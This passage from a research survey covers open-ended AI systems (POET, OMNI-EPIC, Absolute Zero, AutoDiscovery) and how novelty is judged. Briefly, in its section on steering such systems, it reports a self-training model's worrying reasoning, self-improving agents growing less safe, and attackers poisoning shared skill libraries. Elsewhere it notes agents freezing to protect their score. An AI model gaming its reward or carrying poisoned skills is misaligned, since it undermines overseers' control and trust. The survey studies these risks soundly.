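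*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses and trains two-legged robots to cross them. A small neural network, the agent, controls each robot. A few numbers define a course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. A robot gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. POET counts a course as solved if the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points. It begins with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats four steps:

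1. It picks a course whose agent scores at least 200, copies the course and changes some of its numbers at random, for example by making the tallest stumps 0.2 units taller.
2. The old course's agent tries the new one. POET rejects the course as too hard if the agent scores below 50, and as too easy if it scores above 300. It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones, and pairs each course it admits with a copy of the agent.
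3. Every agent trains on its own course.
4. From time to time, POET tries each agent on the other courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In the experiments, POET kept up to 20 courses active and retired the oldest to make room for new ones. Nobody specified a target course. POET's admission rule is a minimal criterion, like the one in Soros and Stanley's conditions for open-ended evolution, but it applies to the courses as well as to the agents that solve them.

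Transfer lets a skill from one course help on another. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough there. POET then created a version with small stumps and started a copy of this agent on it. The copy kept stumbling until, after several hundred rounds of training, it learned to stand up and jump. When POET tried the copy on the original flat course, it beat the crouching agent and replaced it. With the same amount of training, the upright agent scored 349 and the crouching one 309. About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts in each run succeeded. When the researchers turned transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest of their three classes.

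They also tested whether agents could learn POET's courses without POET, by training new agents directly on each of five courses that POET had generated and solved, using the same learning algorithm. The best scores were between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The agents typically walked up to a difficult obstacle and stood still, because a fall carried a 100-point penalty. This is the same kind of deception as in the earlier maze experiments, since standing still protects the score but prevents the agent from learning to jump.

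In a fairer comparison, the agent trained on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target, with as much computation as POET had used on that target. This often worked for the easiest of the three classes of target but consistently failed to match POET on the two harder ones, so the detours through other courses evidently mattered. But the researchers chose the targets from courses POET had already solved, much as the Picbreeder experiment took its targets from what users had already found. They didn't test whether POET could reach a course chosen in advance, and they say it can't guarantee reaching one.

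### A more general measure of novelty

The original POET measured how new a course was by comparing its obstacle settings, so it could only detect differences that its designers had listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a measure that works for any kind of task. Every agent, past and present, tries the new course, and the program ranks them by score. The course counts as new if the ranking is unusual. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among high stumps.

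Suppose the program records the ranks of three agents as −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If their order on a course with stumps is the reverse of their order on flat ground, the distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. If the order stays the same, the distance is zero, however different the courses look. This measure ignores superficial variety, which had misdirected novelty search when robots could wander outside the maze.

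The measure also allowed Enhanced POET to drop the fixed list of obstacles. Instead, a small network of mathematical functions, like those that draw Picbreeder's pictures, sets the height of the ground at each point. The network can grow, so the terrain can become more detailed. When both measures were used with the original obstacles, the general one needed about 82% more training than the hand-made one to reach the same range of courses.

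Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents created so far and that the system later solved. The original POET's count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count rose a little more slowly after 30,000 rounds but was still rising when the experiment ended at 60,000. The researchers also repeated the comparison with direct training, this time using two learning algorithms and ground that gradually rose from flat to its full height. Direct training could solve courses from early in a run but did much worse on later ones.

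### Why the novelty runs out

The original POET leveled off because it had only a few types of obstacle, each with a maximum size. Wang and colleagues expect Enhanced POET to stop eventually too. Its robot always has the same body, so at some point it will run out of new kinds of ground it can physically cross.

Novelty can level off even when an agent has a very large number of tasks. DeepMind's AdA had a pool of 25 billion, and its novelty leveled off after about a month of training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) explains that a program generated the pool beforehand by combining 50,000 simulated worlds with 500,000 games. Each game has a goal and rules. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they vanish and a purple cube appears. AdA may have to discover the rules by trial and error.

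Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything, so the researchers filtered them. One method compared AdA's score with that of a player that does nothing. Another kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible score. With either filter, AdA learned far more than it did from random tasks. The tasks also became more complex as AdA improved, although neither filter explicitly selected for complexity. After training, AdA could work out unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did.

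The variety of skills that AdA's tasks required ran out, but the tasks themselves can't have. AdA's main single-player training run lasted 100 billion time steps, and each attempt at a task takes at least 75, so it made at most about 1.3 billion attempts. Even if every attempt had been at a different task, AdA would have trained on only about 5% of the pool. A game with purple cubes and a game with black ones are different tasks, but an agent that has mastered one has little to learn from the other. People could solve a test task that required using one object to move another, and AdA could not, because such situations were extremely rare in its world.

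A larger task pool improved AdA's results, and it helped larger networks more. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a longer-lasting system would need both a richer world and a more capable agent. They suggest using the web as the environment, or learned simulators such as Genie, which generates playable worlds.

### Asking a language model for the next task

Program code can describe a far wider range of tasks than a list of obstacles can, and language models can write code. They can also predict which tasks people consider worthwhile, which POET's rules don't take into account. *Voyager* (2023) describes an early system that uses both abilities to play Minecraft, a building game without a fixed goal. A program sends GPT-4 a description of the player's situation and progress and prompts it to propose the next task. GPT-4 then writes code to carry out the task, and if the code works, the program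 adds it to a library of skills for later tasks. The model's weights never change, so the library holds everything the system learns. Hughes and colleagues credit the system with unlocking the game's technology tree, in which players need simple tools to make better ones.

Such libraries work less well in some other settings. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark on which human-written skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. The libraries may work better in Minecraft because the game shows almost immediately whether a piece of code works.

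When the range of possible tasks is wide, many of them are pointless. An agent can learn to kick a ball into a goal, then into a goal slightly further to the left, and so on forever. A system that chooses tasks by learning progress, meaning how fast the agent is improving at them, may select all of these. *OMNI* (2023) describes a system that uses a language model to pick out the learnable tasks that are also interesting. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

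Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended this to tasks that the system writes itself. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The program picks a random task from its archive and finds similar ones, including some that agents failed to learn. It shows these to a language model and asks for a new task that is learnable and interesting.
2. A language model turns the description into code for a simulated world, a reward and a rule for when the attempt ends. If the code doesn't run, the model has up to five chances to fix it.
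3. A language model compares the result with the most similar tasks in the archive. If it finds the new task uninteresting, the program discards it.
4. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from the skills of an agent that has learned a similar one.
5. Code written by the language model checks whether the robot has succeeded. If not, the model revises the task, for example by simplifying the world. After too many failures, the program stores the task as a failure.

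In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it too. Another agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms involved no pushing. In this run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six. The automatic checks of success agreed with human judgments 72.7% of the time, so some of the successes were probably recorded by mistake.

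Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 rounds without training any robots, assuming that every task could be learned. The three starting tasks contained no moving objects, but many later ones had moving platforms, levers or obstacles. Removing the archive, or both the request for interesting tasks and the filter, significantly reduced the range of tasks. In shorter runs with trained robots, the number of interesting tasks that agents had learned kept rising until limited resources ended the runs. That count is weaker evidence than the range of tasks, because a language model judged which tasks were interesting, and the system also uses a language model's judgment to select tasks. A later section covers how well models make that judgment.

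The researchers searched online and found no copies of the environments, but they could not rule out that some resembled ones in the model's training data. The system can also create only what the simulator supports, so a task can involve bridges and balls but not chemistry. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting the model write new simulators, which would in principle remove this limit.

### Training on problems that the model poses

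Voyager and OMNI-EPIC leave the language model unchanged, whereas *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to solve problems that it proposes itself. A Python interpreter checks the answers. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces the given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs.

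When it proposes a problem, the model sees some of its earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. Python then runs the proposed program. It must finish without an error, give the same output twice and avoid certain functions that could damage the computer. Next, the model makes several attempts to solve the problem. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing it is

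*r* = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and *r* = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1.

If the model attempts a problem eight times, the reward for proposing it is 0.875 if one attempt succeeds, 0.25 if six succeed, and zero if all or none do. The model therefore learns to propose problems at the edge of its ability, much as POET's admission rule keeps courses at the edge of its agents' ability. Training can begin with a single example, a program that returns its input.

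The trained models improved on standard tests of programming and mathematics, although no human-written problems were in this phase of their training:

| Starting model | Programming score, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5, 31.6 | 3.4, 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2, 54.9 | 18.8, 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6, 61.6 | 23.9, 39.1 |
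| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0, 63.6 | 20.2, 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored an average of 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Llama gained less from its own problems than from human-written ones. The larger Qwen models gained more than the smaller ones, which suggests that a model must already have some skill to generate useful problems for itself. The models had acquired that skill from human-written code and text, so "zero" refers only to the data in this last phase of training.

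These results show that self-posed problems can be good exercises, but not that they are worth solving for their own sake. The reward measures difficulty for the current model, so a tedious chain of multiplications that the model gets right once in eight attempts gets the same reward as an equally hard problem with a surprising answer. The tests also used one answer per question, so they can't settle whether this training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues started the same dispute about reinforcement learning on human-written problems.

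### Choosing questions inside a fixed frame

Newer systems have more freedom. AutoDiscovery, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, receives datasets but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, estimates how likely it is to be true, runs an experiment on the data, and then estimates again. The system rewards surprise, measured by how much the estimate changes, and uses these rewards to decide which hypotheses to develop further.

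Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, consider AutoDiscovery the current system closest to choosing its own direction, but they argue that even it works within datasets that people have chosen. AlphaEvolve and FunSearch decide which candidate to try next, but people supply the problem and the scorer. Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent open-ended only if it could propose its own problem domain, benchmark or measure of success, and refine it based on what it learns.

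They claim more broadly that current agents sample many possibilities but aren't curious. Following earlier research on artificial curiosity, they require a curious agent to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions for what it expects to learn, and keep the improvement after the original observations have left its context. For example, an agent studying a new material is only sampling if it generates varied hypotheses and tests them in any order, but is curious if it picks the experiment on which its hypotheses disagree most and retains what it learns. By this standard Voyager isn't curious, because its library stores what worked but doesn't predict how the game will respond.

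A language model's predictions improve as its context fills with observations, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this is a kind of learning. But they argue that the agent doesn't usually choose its actions to improve those predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the context runs out. Both points describe how people have built agents so far, and Amayuelas and colleagues agree that a system designed around learning in context could become curious.

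A system can also create new problems without being curious in this sense. POET predicts nothing about its courses before agents try them, yet it invented courses that no other tested method could solve. The argument about the frame matters more here, and Chen and colleagues support it with different evidence. They cite an essay in which Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, but that choosing which problems matter was still a bottleneck.

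A few systems from 2026 can revise how they measure success, which AlphaEvolve can't, though people still gave them a purpose at the start. Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluators along with its agents because a fixed test may stop being useful as the agents improve. In Escher-Loop, agents improve themselves and other agents while the benchmark also changes.

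### Does the request only move up a level?

A skeptic can object that these loops still depend on a human prompt. A person asks an ordinary search for a solution to a problem but asks OMNI-EPIC for an interesting problem. If a future system invented its own standard of interest, somebody would have to ask it for a good standard. On this view, each new loop makes the human request more abstract, but the objective always ultimately comes from a person.

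The experiments partly support the objection. Removing both the request for interesting tasks and the filter made OMNI-EPIC's tasks less varied. Both rely on the model's sense of what is interesting, which it learned from human writing.

But a higher-level request contains much less of the answer. OMNI-EPIC's instructions stayed the same for 200 rounds, so the differences between its tasks, such as retrieving objects and crossing moving platforms, came from the model, the growing archive and random choices. A request for "an interesting idea" supplies almost no bits of guidance, in Wen and colleagues' terms, because it barely distinguishes one idea from thousands of others. Moving the request up a level therefore lets more of the novelty come from the system, even if the request never disappears.

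The regress can also end without a request, as it does in evolution. The condition that organisms survive and reproduce led to giraffes without specifying them. A program can work similarly. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* describes a predecessor, minimal criterion coevolution, in which mazes evolve together with neural networks that try to solve them. A maze may reproduce if at least one network can solve it, and a network may reproduce if it can solve at least one maze. The mazes become more complex and varied, although no rule rewards complexity or variety.

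Unlike in nature, a person wrote that rule. But the rule doesn't describe what to produce, so it would be misleading to say that the person asked for the mazes. A survival condition also provides little direction, which is a more serious problem. In the maze system, nothing pushes a network to improve once it can solve a maze, and complexity arises only by drift. Evolution ran for billions of years across a whole planet. Developers who want results that people care about, within a budget, have good reason to add human preferences, which reintroduces a request for particular kinds of output.

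People don't choose their starting point either. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whom Amayuelas and colleagues cite, described curiosity as a drive triggered by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. Nobody decides to have that drive, and hunger, status and school examinations also influence which questions people ask. If an unchosen starting point meant that a question couldn't be one's own, no mathematician would have posed a new problem, and the objection would apply to people as much as to machines.

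A narrower version of the objection still holds. People revise their sense of what is interesting as they learn, and a field can come to care about questions that its founders would not have understood. In OMNI-EPIC the archive grows, but the model that judges what is interesting stays the same. Faldor and colleagues think that such a model might make good judgments well beyond human data if it saw enough of the system's own discoveries, but they haven't tested this. It would be informative to run the loop for a long time and check whether its later choices make sense only to people who have followed the whole history.

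### Steering a system that is meant to surprise

The freedom to choose new problems also makes such a system hard to control. Developers can usually adjust an ordinary learning program by changing its objective. Hughes and colleagues note that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to change and are "increasingly unpredictable by design". If people could specify in advance everything the system should produce, it would no longer be open-ended for them. According to Hughes and colleagues, how to direct such a system while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

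The risk depends on what the system can do. A system that generates strange obstacle courses harms nobody, but one that explores chemistry could find something dangerous. One that acts on the internet could do damage just by trying things out, since open-ended search explores aggressively. Hughes and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning methods that limit an agent's side effects while it explores.

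They also suggest letting people guide the search by their choices, as Picbreeder's users did. Those users could look at every picture on the screen, but nobody can inspect millions of theorems or programs, so the system would have to draw attention to the surprising results that matter, including ones its users didn't know to look for. People would also have to understand these results well enough to give useful feedback. Hughes and colleagues note that if people can no longer learn from the results, the system is both unsafe and no longer open-ended from a human point of view.

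Another way to steer the loop is to restrict which problems enter it. Absolute Zero does this by banning certain Python functions, without anyone having to specify which problems the model should pose. But such a filter only blocks dangers its designers thought of, and it only checks the problems, not the model's reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues trained the Llama model, it occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". They conclude that this kind of training needs more work on safety.

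Later studies have found that problems can build up over time. Chen and colleagues cite work in which self-improving agents became less capable and less safe without any attacker. That work proposes regular points of human oversight. An attacker can introduce a single bad influence into an agent's stored skills, which can then grow stronger over later rounds and spread to other agents that share the library. Errors can persist because the archive keeps them as possible stepping stones, whereas an error in a single answer is lost when the conversation ends.

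Some developers respond by limiting what may change. SHARP, a financial trading system that Chen and colleagues describe, improves only a structured set of written rules, which people can read, compare with earlier versions and restore if a change goes wrong. This gives people real control, but it fixes the form that every improvement must take. An open-ended agent, as Amayuelas and colleagues define it, would have to be able to change constraints of this kind.

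## Judging which new things are worth keeping

A loop that generates its own problems soon produces more than anyone can use, and no proof checker can determine which ones matter. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to make that choice. Researchers have also tried to define interestingness with a formula, or to learn it from choices people have already made.

### Interest as learning

Under the oldest formal measures, something is interesting if an observer learns from it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who began working on artificial curiosity around 1990, proposed a measure called compression progress. The observer stores everything it has seen in as few bits as it can. When it discovers a regularity, it can store the same history in fewer bits, and its reward is the number of bits saved.

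Suppose a table of a planet's positions takes up 10,000 bits. An observer who works out that the orbit is an ellipse can store the ellipse and the small remaining errors in 3,000 bits, so the discovery scores 7,000, the number of bits saved. Random noise and familiar patterns score zero because neither lets the observer shorten its record any further. The score depends on the observer, as in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness.

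Learning progress, or how fast an agent improves at a task, is easier to calculate. If the agent's success rate rises from 10% to 40% on one task and from 90% to 92% on another, a program that uses this measure chooses the first.

Both measures reward any regularity that the observer can learn, even a useless one, such as the bus timetable of a town the observer will never visit. OMNI therefore combines learning progress with a language model's assessment of which tasks are interesting.

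### Surprise and AutoDiscovery

Bayesian surprise measures how much a piece of evidence changes a belief. For a statement that is either true or false, it is

Σ *p*_new · log₂(*p*_new / *p*_old),

where the sum covers both possibilities. If an experiment raises someone's confidence in a hypothesis from 50% to 90%, the surprise is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Raising it from 10% to 90% gives 2.54 bits, because the evidence overturns an earlier opinion. A frame of television noise is extremely improbable but changes no belief, so it carries no surprise in this sense.

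AutoDiscovery, the system that receives datasets but no research question, uses a version of this measure (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, *AUTODISCOVERY*, 2025). To estimate a language model's belief in a hypothesis, it asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without evidence and then with the result of an experiment. It combines both sets of answers to get the final belief.

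Suppose the model answers "true" in 2 of 10 tries before the experiment and in 9 of 10 after it. The method pools the answers and adds one imaginary vote for each side, so the belief rises from 3/12, or 25%, to 12/22, or about 55%. AutoDiscovery counts a result as a surprise only when the belief crosses 50%, so it counts this one. If the model had answered "true" only 7 times after the experiment, the belief would have reached about 45%, and the result would not have counted.

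The hypotheses form a tree. The program picks a branch that has produced many surprises or that it has seldom tried, shows the model the earlier experiments on that branch, and prompts it for a new hypothesis. The model then writes and runs code to test it on the data.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies did. They also replaced Bayesian surprise with simpler rewards, in which the model just said whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technology then rated the hypotheses that each version had found:

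| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in the model's belief seems to have worked far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. But people did not find the hypotheses that surprised them any more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues think that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search. Alternatively, the raters may have understood the words well enough, and surprise may be a different quality from interest or usefulness.

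A search for surprises also tends to collect flukes. If 500 false hypotheses each had a 5% chance of passing a statistical test, about 25 would pass, and many of those would be surprising because they are false. Two annotators judged 98% of the experiments they checked on one dataset to be valid and correctly coded, but that doesn't show whether the findings would hold in new data.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

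A researcher can infer what is interesting from what people choose, rather than defining it in advance. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did this for Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Its contributors list the main results of each file, maintain lists of important theorems, and refer to some theorems by name. Gangloff treated each practice as a separate judgment of what matters.

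Each theorem received a score based on features that a program can calculate as soon as the theorem is proved. These include the lengths of the statement and the proof, the length of the chain of earlier results behind it, and the variety of subfields the proof draws on. In pairs of theorems from the same subfield where only one was a listed main result, the score ranked the main result higher 78% of the time, compared with 83% for theorems on the curated lists and for named theorems. A language model given only the statements was right 76% to 81% of the time, and combining the two methods raised this to 81% to 87%.

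The three practices also largely agreed, since a single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive power of separate weights for each practice. Theorems tended to score well if they had a long proof relative to their statement and drew on several subfields. Counting how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the prediction.

This is encouraging for a system that has to choose among its own theorems, but the choice would often be harder, because the system could generate dozens of versions of one result, some slightly weaker and some slightly more general. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, choosing with the features found the original 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing, and did little better than chance on kinds of variants that were missing from the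 training data.

The method also learns from past choices, so it may undervalue a theorem that matters for an unfamiliar reason. But tastes seem stable over a decade or so. In a separate test on ordinary research papers, weights fitted to papers from 2010 to 2018 worked just as well on papers from 2025 and 2026.

### Experts rate research ideas

A research idea has no proof to measure, and carrying it out can take months. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) therefore asked experts to compare ideas from people with ideas from a language model. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each on new ways of prompting language models. For every human idea, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic. Another model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing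 where they came from.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers rated the human ideas 4.84 for novelty on average and the AI ideas 5.64. When Si picked the best AI ideas by hand instead of letting a model rank them, their average novelty score was 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The study compared the system's best ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. The system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that each person submitted one idea. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

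The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked how well one half's scores predicted which ideas the other half would place in the top or bottom quarter. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two major conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

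Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 other researchers carry out some of these ideas. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic they knew. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. They each spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the AI system.

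| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but when each idea counts once, the difference is too small to rule out chance. The results therefore show that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

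Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work. Afterwards they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, used too much computing, or lacked a proper comparison. In six AI projects, the researchers had also used an automatic test instead of an expensive study with human participants, but excluding these projects didn't change the conclusions.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because trying an idea doesn't make it less new. The first scores may partly have measured how original the proposals sounded. The AI system had also chosen its ideas using a model's ratings of the proposals, which favors ideas that look better than they are.

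The experiment tested only prompting methods and a 2024 model, and nobody seems to have repeated it with human researchers and a current model. Later work has mostly relied on model judges. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used such judges and found a trade-off between originality and feasibility. With GPT-5.4, the system from the 2024 study scored 7.16 for originality and 4.37 for feasibility. The idea generator from another system, The AI Scientist, scored 4.69 and 7.90.

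### Can a model judge novelty?

In the 2024 study, the best model judge agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, which is close to guessing. Newer judges do better. Yu and colleagues compared their judges' scores with the novelty ratings from that study and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. When the human reviewers were split into two halves, the ratings of the halves correlated at only 0.26, or about 0.42 after correcting for the small size of each half. A model can therefore agree with a panel of experts almost as well as a second panel would, although Yu and colleagues used the same ratings while developing one of their judges.

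Agreement with people at this level doesn't make a judge reliable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and other institutions tested how much the verdicts depend on the setup. They searched reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for comments on originality. This produced 154 highly rated ideas that reviewers had called novel and 145 poorly rated ones whose novelty they had disputed, according to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* The researchers also generated 154 ideas with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a single simple prompt, and assumed that these were less novel than the 154 highly rated human ones.

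Six models then judged which of two ideas was more novel. One prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs that included a generated idea, the second prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, whether or not the researchers' assumption about the generated ideas is right.

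The usual remedies helped little. Reducing the models' reasoning effort lowered their scores by at most 7 points and sometimes improved them. Giving them related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. In one case, a model correctly labeled a combination of two concepts as novel, but reversed its answer after it was given one paper about each concept. Two specialized novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

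When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. Published claims that one idea-generating system beats another may therefore depend on the prompt, and a developer could change which system appears more novel without changing either one.

Some of the errors follow a pattern in which models overrate novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models avoid calling an idea "not novel". In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that LLM judges consistently rate research questions written by models as highly novel, while human experts disagree. Many of those questions were narrow or stayed close to a source paper, and the judges often missed this unless the researchers asked about it directly. A loop that uses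 such a judge could fill its archive with small variations and record each as a discovery.

A stricter judge also tends to reject more of the ideas worth keeping. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 95 published papers as 380 new-looking proposals and checked whether the novelty filters in automated research systems would reject them. They also collected 400 AI ideas that a good filter should keep, because they resembled work researchers published only later. The filters that caught the most rewritten papers also tended to reject the most of these ideas.

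Liu and colleagues' own filter, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier claims. It caught 97% of the copies and rejected only 1.5% of the later-published ideas. Checking individual claims is sensible, since a good paper usually combines new and old parts. But the developers were testing their own tool, and it may have been too lenient. It kept nearly all of the later-published ideas, although a manual audit confirmed only about 60% of them as novel.

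### Creativity scores for stories

Automatic scores do no better with fiction, where people can judge the finished work directly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories by people with 100 by five language models. Human readers rated the two sets about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. A model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its scores couldn't distinguish the best AI story from the worst.

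For human-written stories, the judge's ratings of surprise were almost unrelated to the readers' ratings. The Creativity Index, which scores the originality of a text's wording, had a correlation of only 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity, so readers evidently mean something else by "creative". Readers also tended to rate texts slightly lower if they were less predictable to a language model.

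*GENIE* (2026) describes a more modest measure, which scores only novelty against a stated comparison set. A program generates questions about a story's setting, plot and other features, answers them for the new story and for thousands of others written by models, and measures how much the answers differ. A story set in a lighthouse on the Moon could score high for setting but low for plot if many of the other stories are also about two estranged brothers. A writer or developer can use these scores to see what is new about a story, but someone has to judge its quality separately.

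### Concepts whose uses do not exist yet

All these judges evaluate a finished idea by present standards. Cao and Yang argue that this approach fails for the most important kind of novelty, a new concept that changes the questions people can ask. They describe two gaps between current AI and open-ended intelligence. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing a concept and making it a lasting, reusable part of how a system describes the world. The verifier gap is the difficulty of deciding whether to keep that concept before most of its uses exist.

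Their two conditions for a useful concept are that it shortens the total description of a family of tasks, even counting its own definition, and that it makes new tasks achievable. Their example of "number" can illustrate the first condition with some invented figures. Suppose people face 20 tasks, such as checking that every guest has a chair. Without numbers, each task needs its own matching procedure of 50 symbols, for a total of 1,000. With numbers, defining how to count takes 200 symbols and each task takes another 10, for a total of 400. If there were only four tasks, the concept would fail the first condition, because the total would be 240 symbols with it and 200 without it.

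For the second condition, suppose a search can only find solutions of up to 60 symbols. A method for working out how long a village's grain will last might take 300 symbols with matching and 30 with counting. The search can solve this task only if it has the concept of number.

The formal version of the conditions is flawed because it assigns an infinite length to any task the search cannot solve. If the search cannot solve one of the tasks without the concept, the total without it is infinite, so any concept that makes every task solvable passes the first condition, however clumsy it is. If one task remains unsolvable with the concept, both totals are infinite and the concept fails. The first condition makes sense only for tasks the search can solve with or without the concept, like the 20 in the example.

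DreamCoder, which Cao and Yang mention, already invents reusable concepts on a small scale. It solves programming tasks, finds fragments that recur in its solutions, and adds them to its library as named functions. It then uses the larger library to solve further tasks. Unlike Voyager, which stores whole pieces of working code, DreamCoder looks for what different solutions have in common. But it works only with formal programming languages and a fixed range of tasks, so it narrows the vocabulary gap only in that setting. It avoids the verifier gap because people supply the test of success before any new function appears.

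The verifier gap can involve not knowing in advance what would count as success, as well as a long wait for results. A drug trial may take years, but its criteria for success are set before it starts. When physicists introduced entropy, however, many of the theories and technologies that later made it valuable did not exist, so no test at the time could have measured its full worth.

Gangloff's results provide some evidence for this gap. Definitions, the concepts of a mathematical library, were much harder to judge in advance than theorems. Features available when someone wrote a definition ranked the important one higher in 61% of pairs, compared with 55% for a language model and 68% for later use. Mathematicians seem to value definitions for what they make possible, whereas they value theorems for their content.

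But some new concepts prove useful at once. The definition that Alpöge announced in December 2026 mattered because it led to proofs that number theorists already wanted and that a proof checker can verify. The gap is widest for concepts that don't help with any existing problem.

Cao and Yang suggest that a community of exploring agents could keep apparently useless concepts until a use appears, much as curiosity-driven researchers do. Gangloff similarly proposes keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by their use. The archives in novelty search and POET already keep stepping stones before anyone knows where they will lead. Storing a definition takes almost no space, but trying it out takes computing time, and a system with a million stored concepts must still choose which to try on the next problem.

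## What models produce when nobody sets the goal

The judges in the last section rated ideas one at a time. Taste matters more when a model chooses repeatedly, because each choice affects its next options. Several experiments from 2026 remove most or all of the assigned task and record what the models produce over time.

### Picbreeder without people

The most direct comparison with people uses Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures they liked. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. One session works as follows:

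1. The agent sees 100 pictures from the shared archive, including top-rated, recent, often-bred and random ones. It picks one to breed from, or starts with random pictures.
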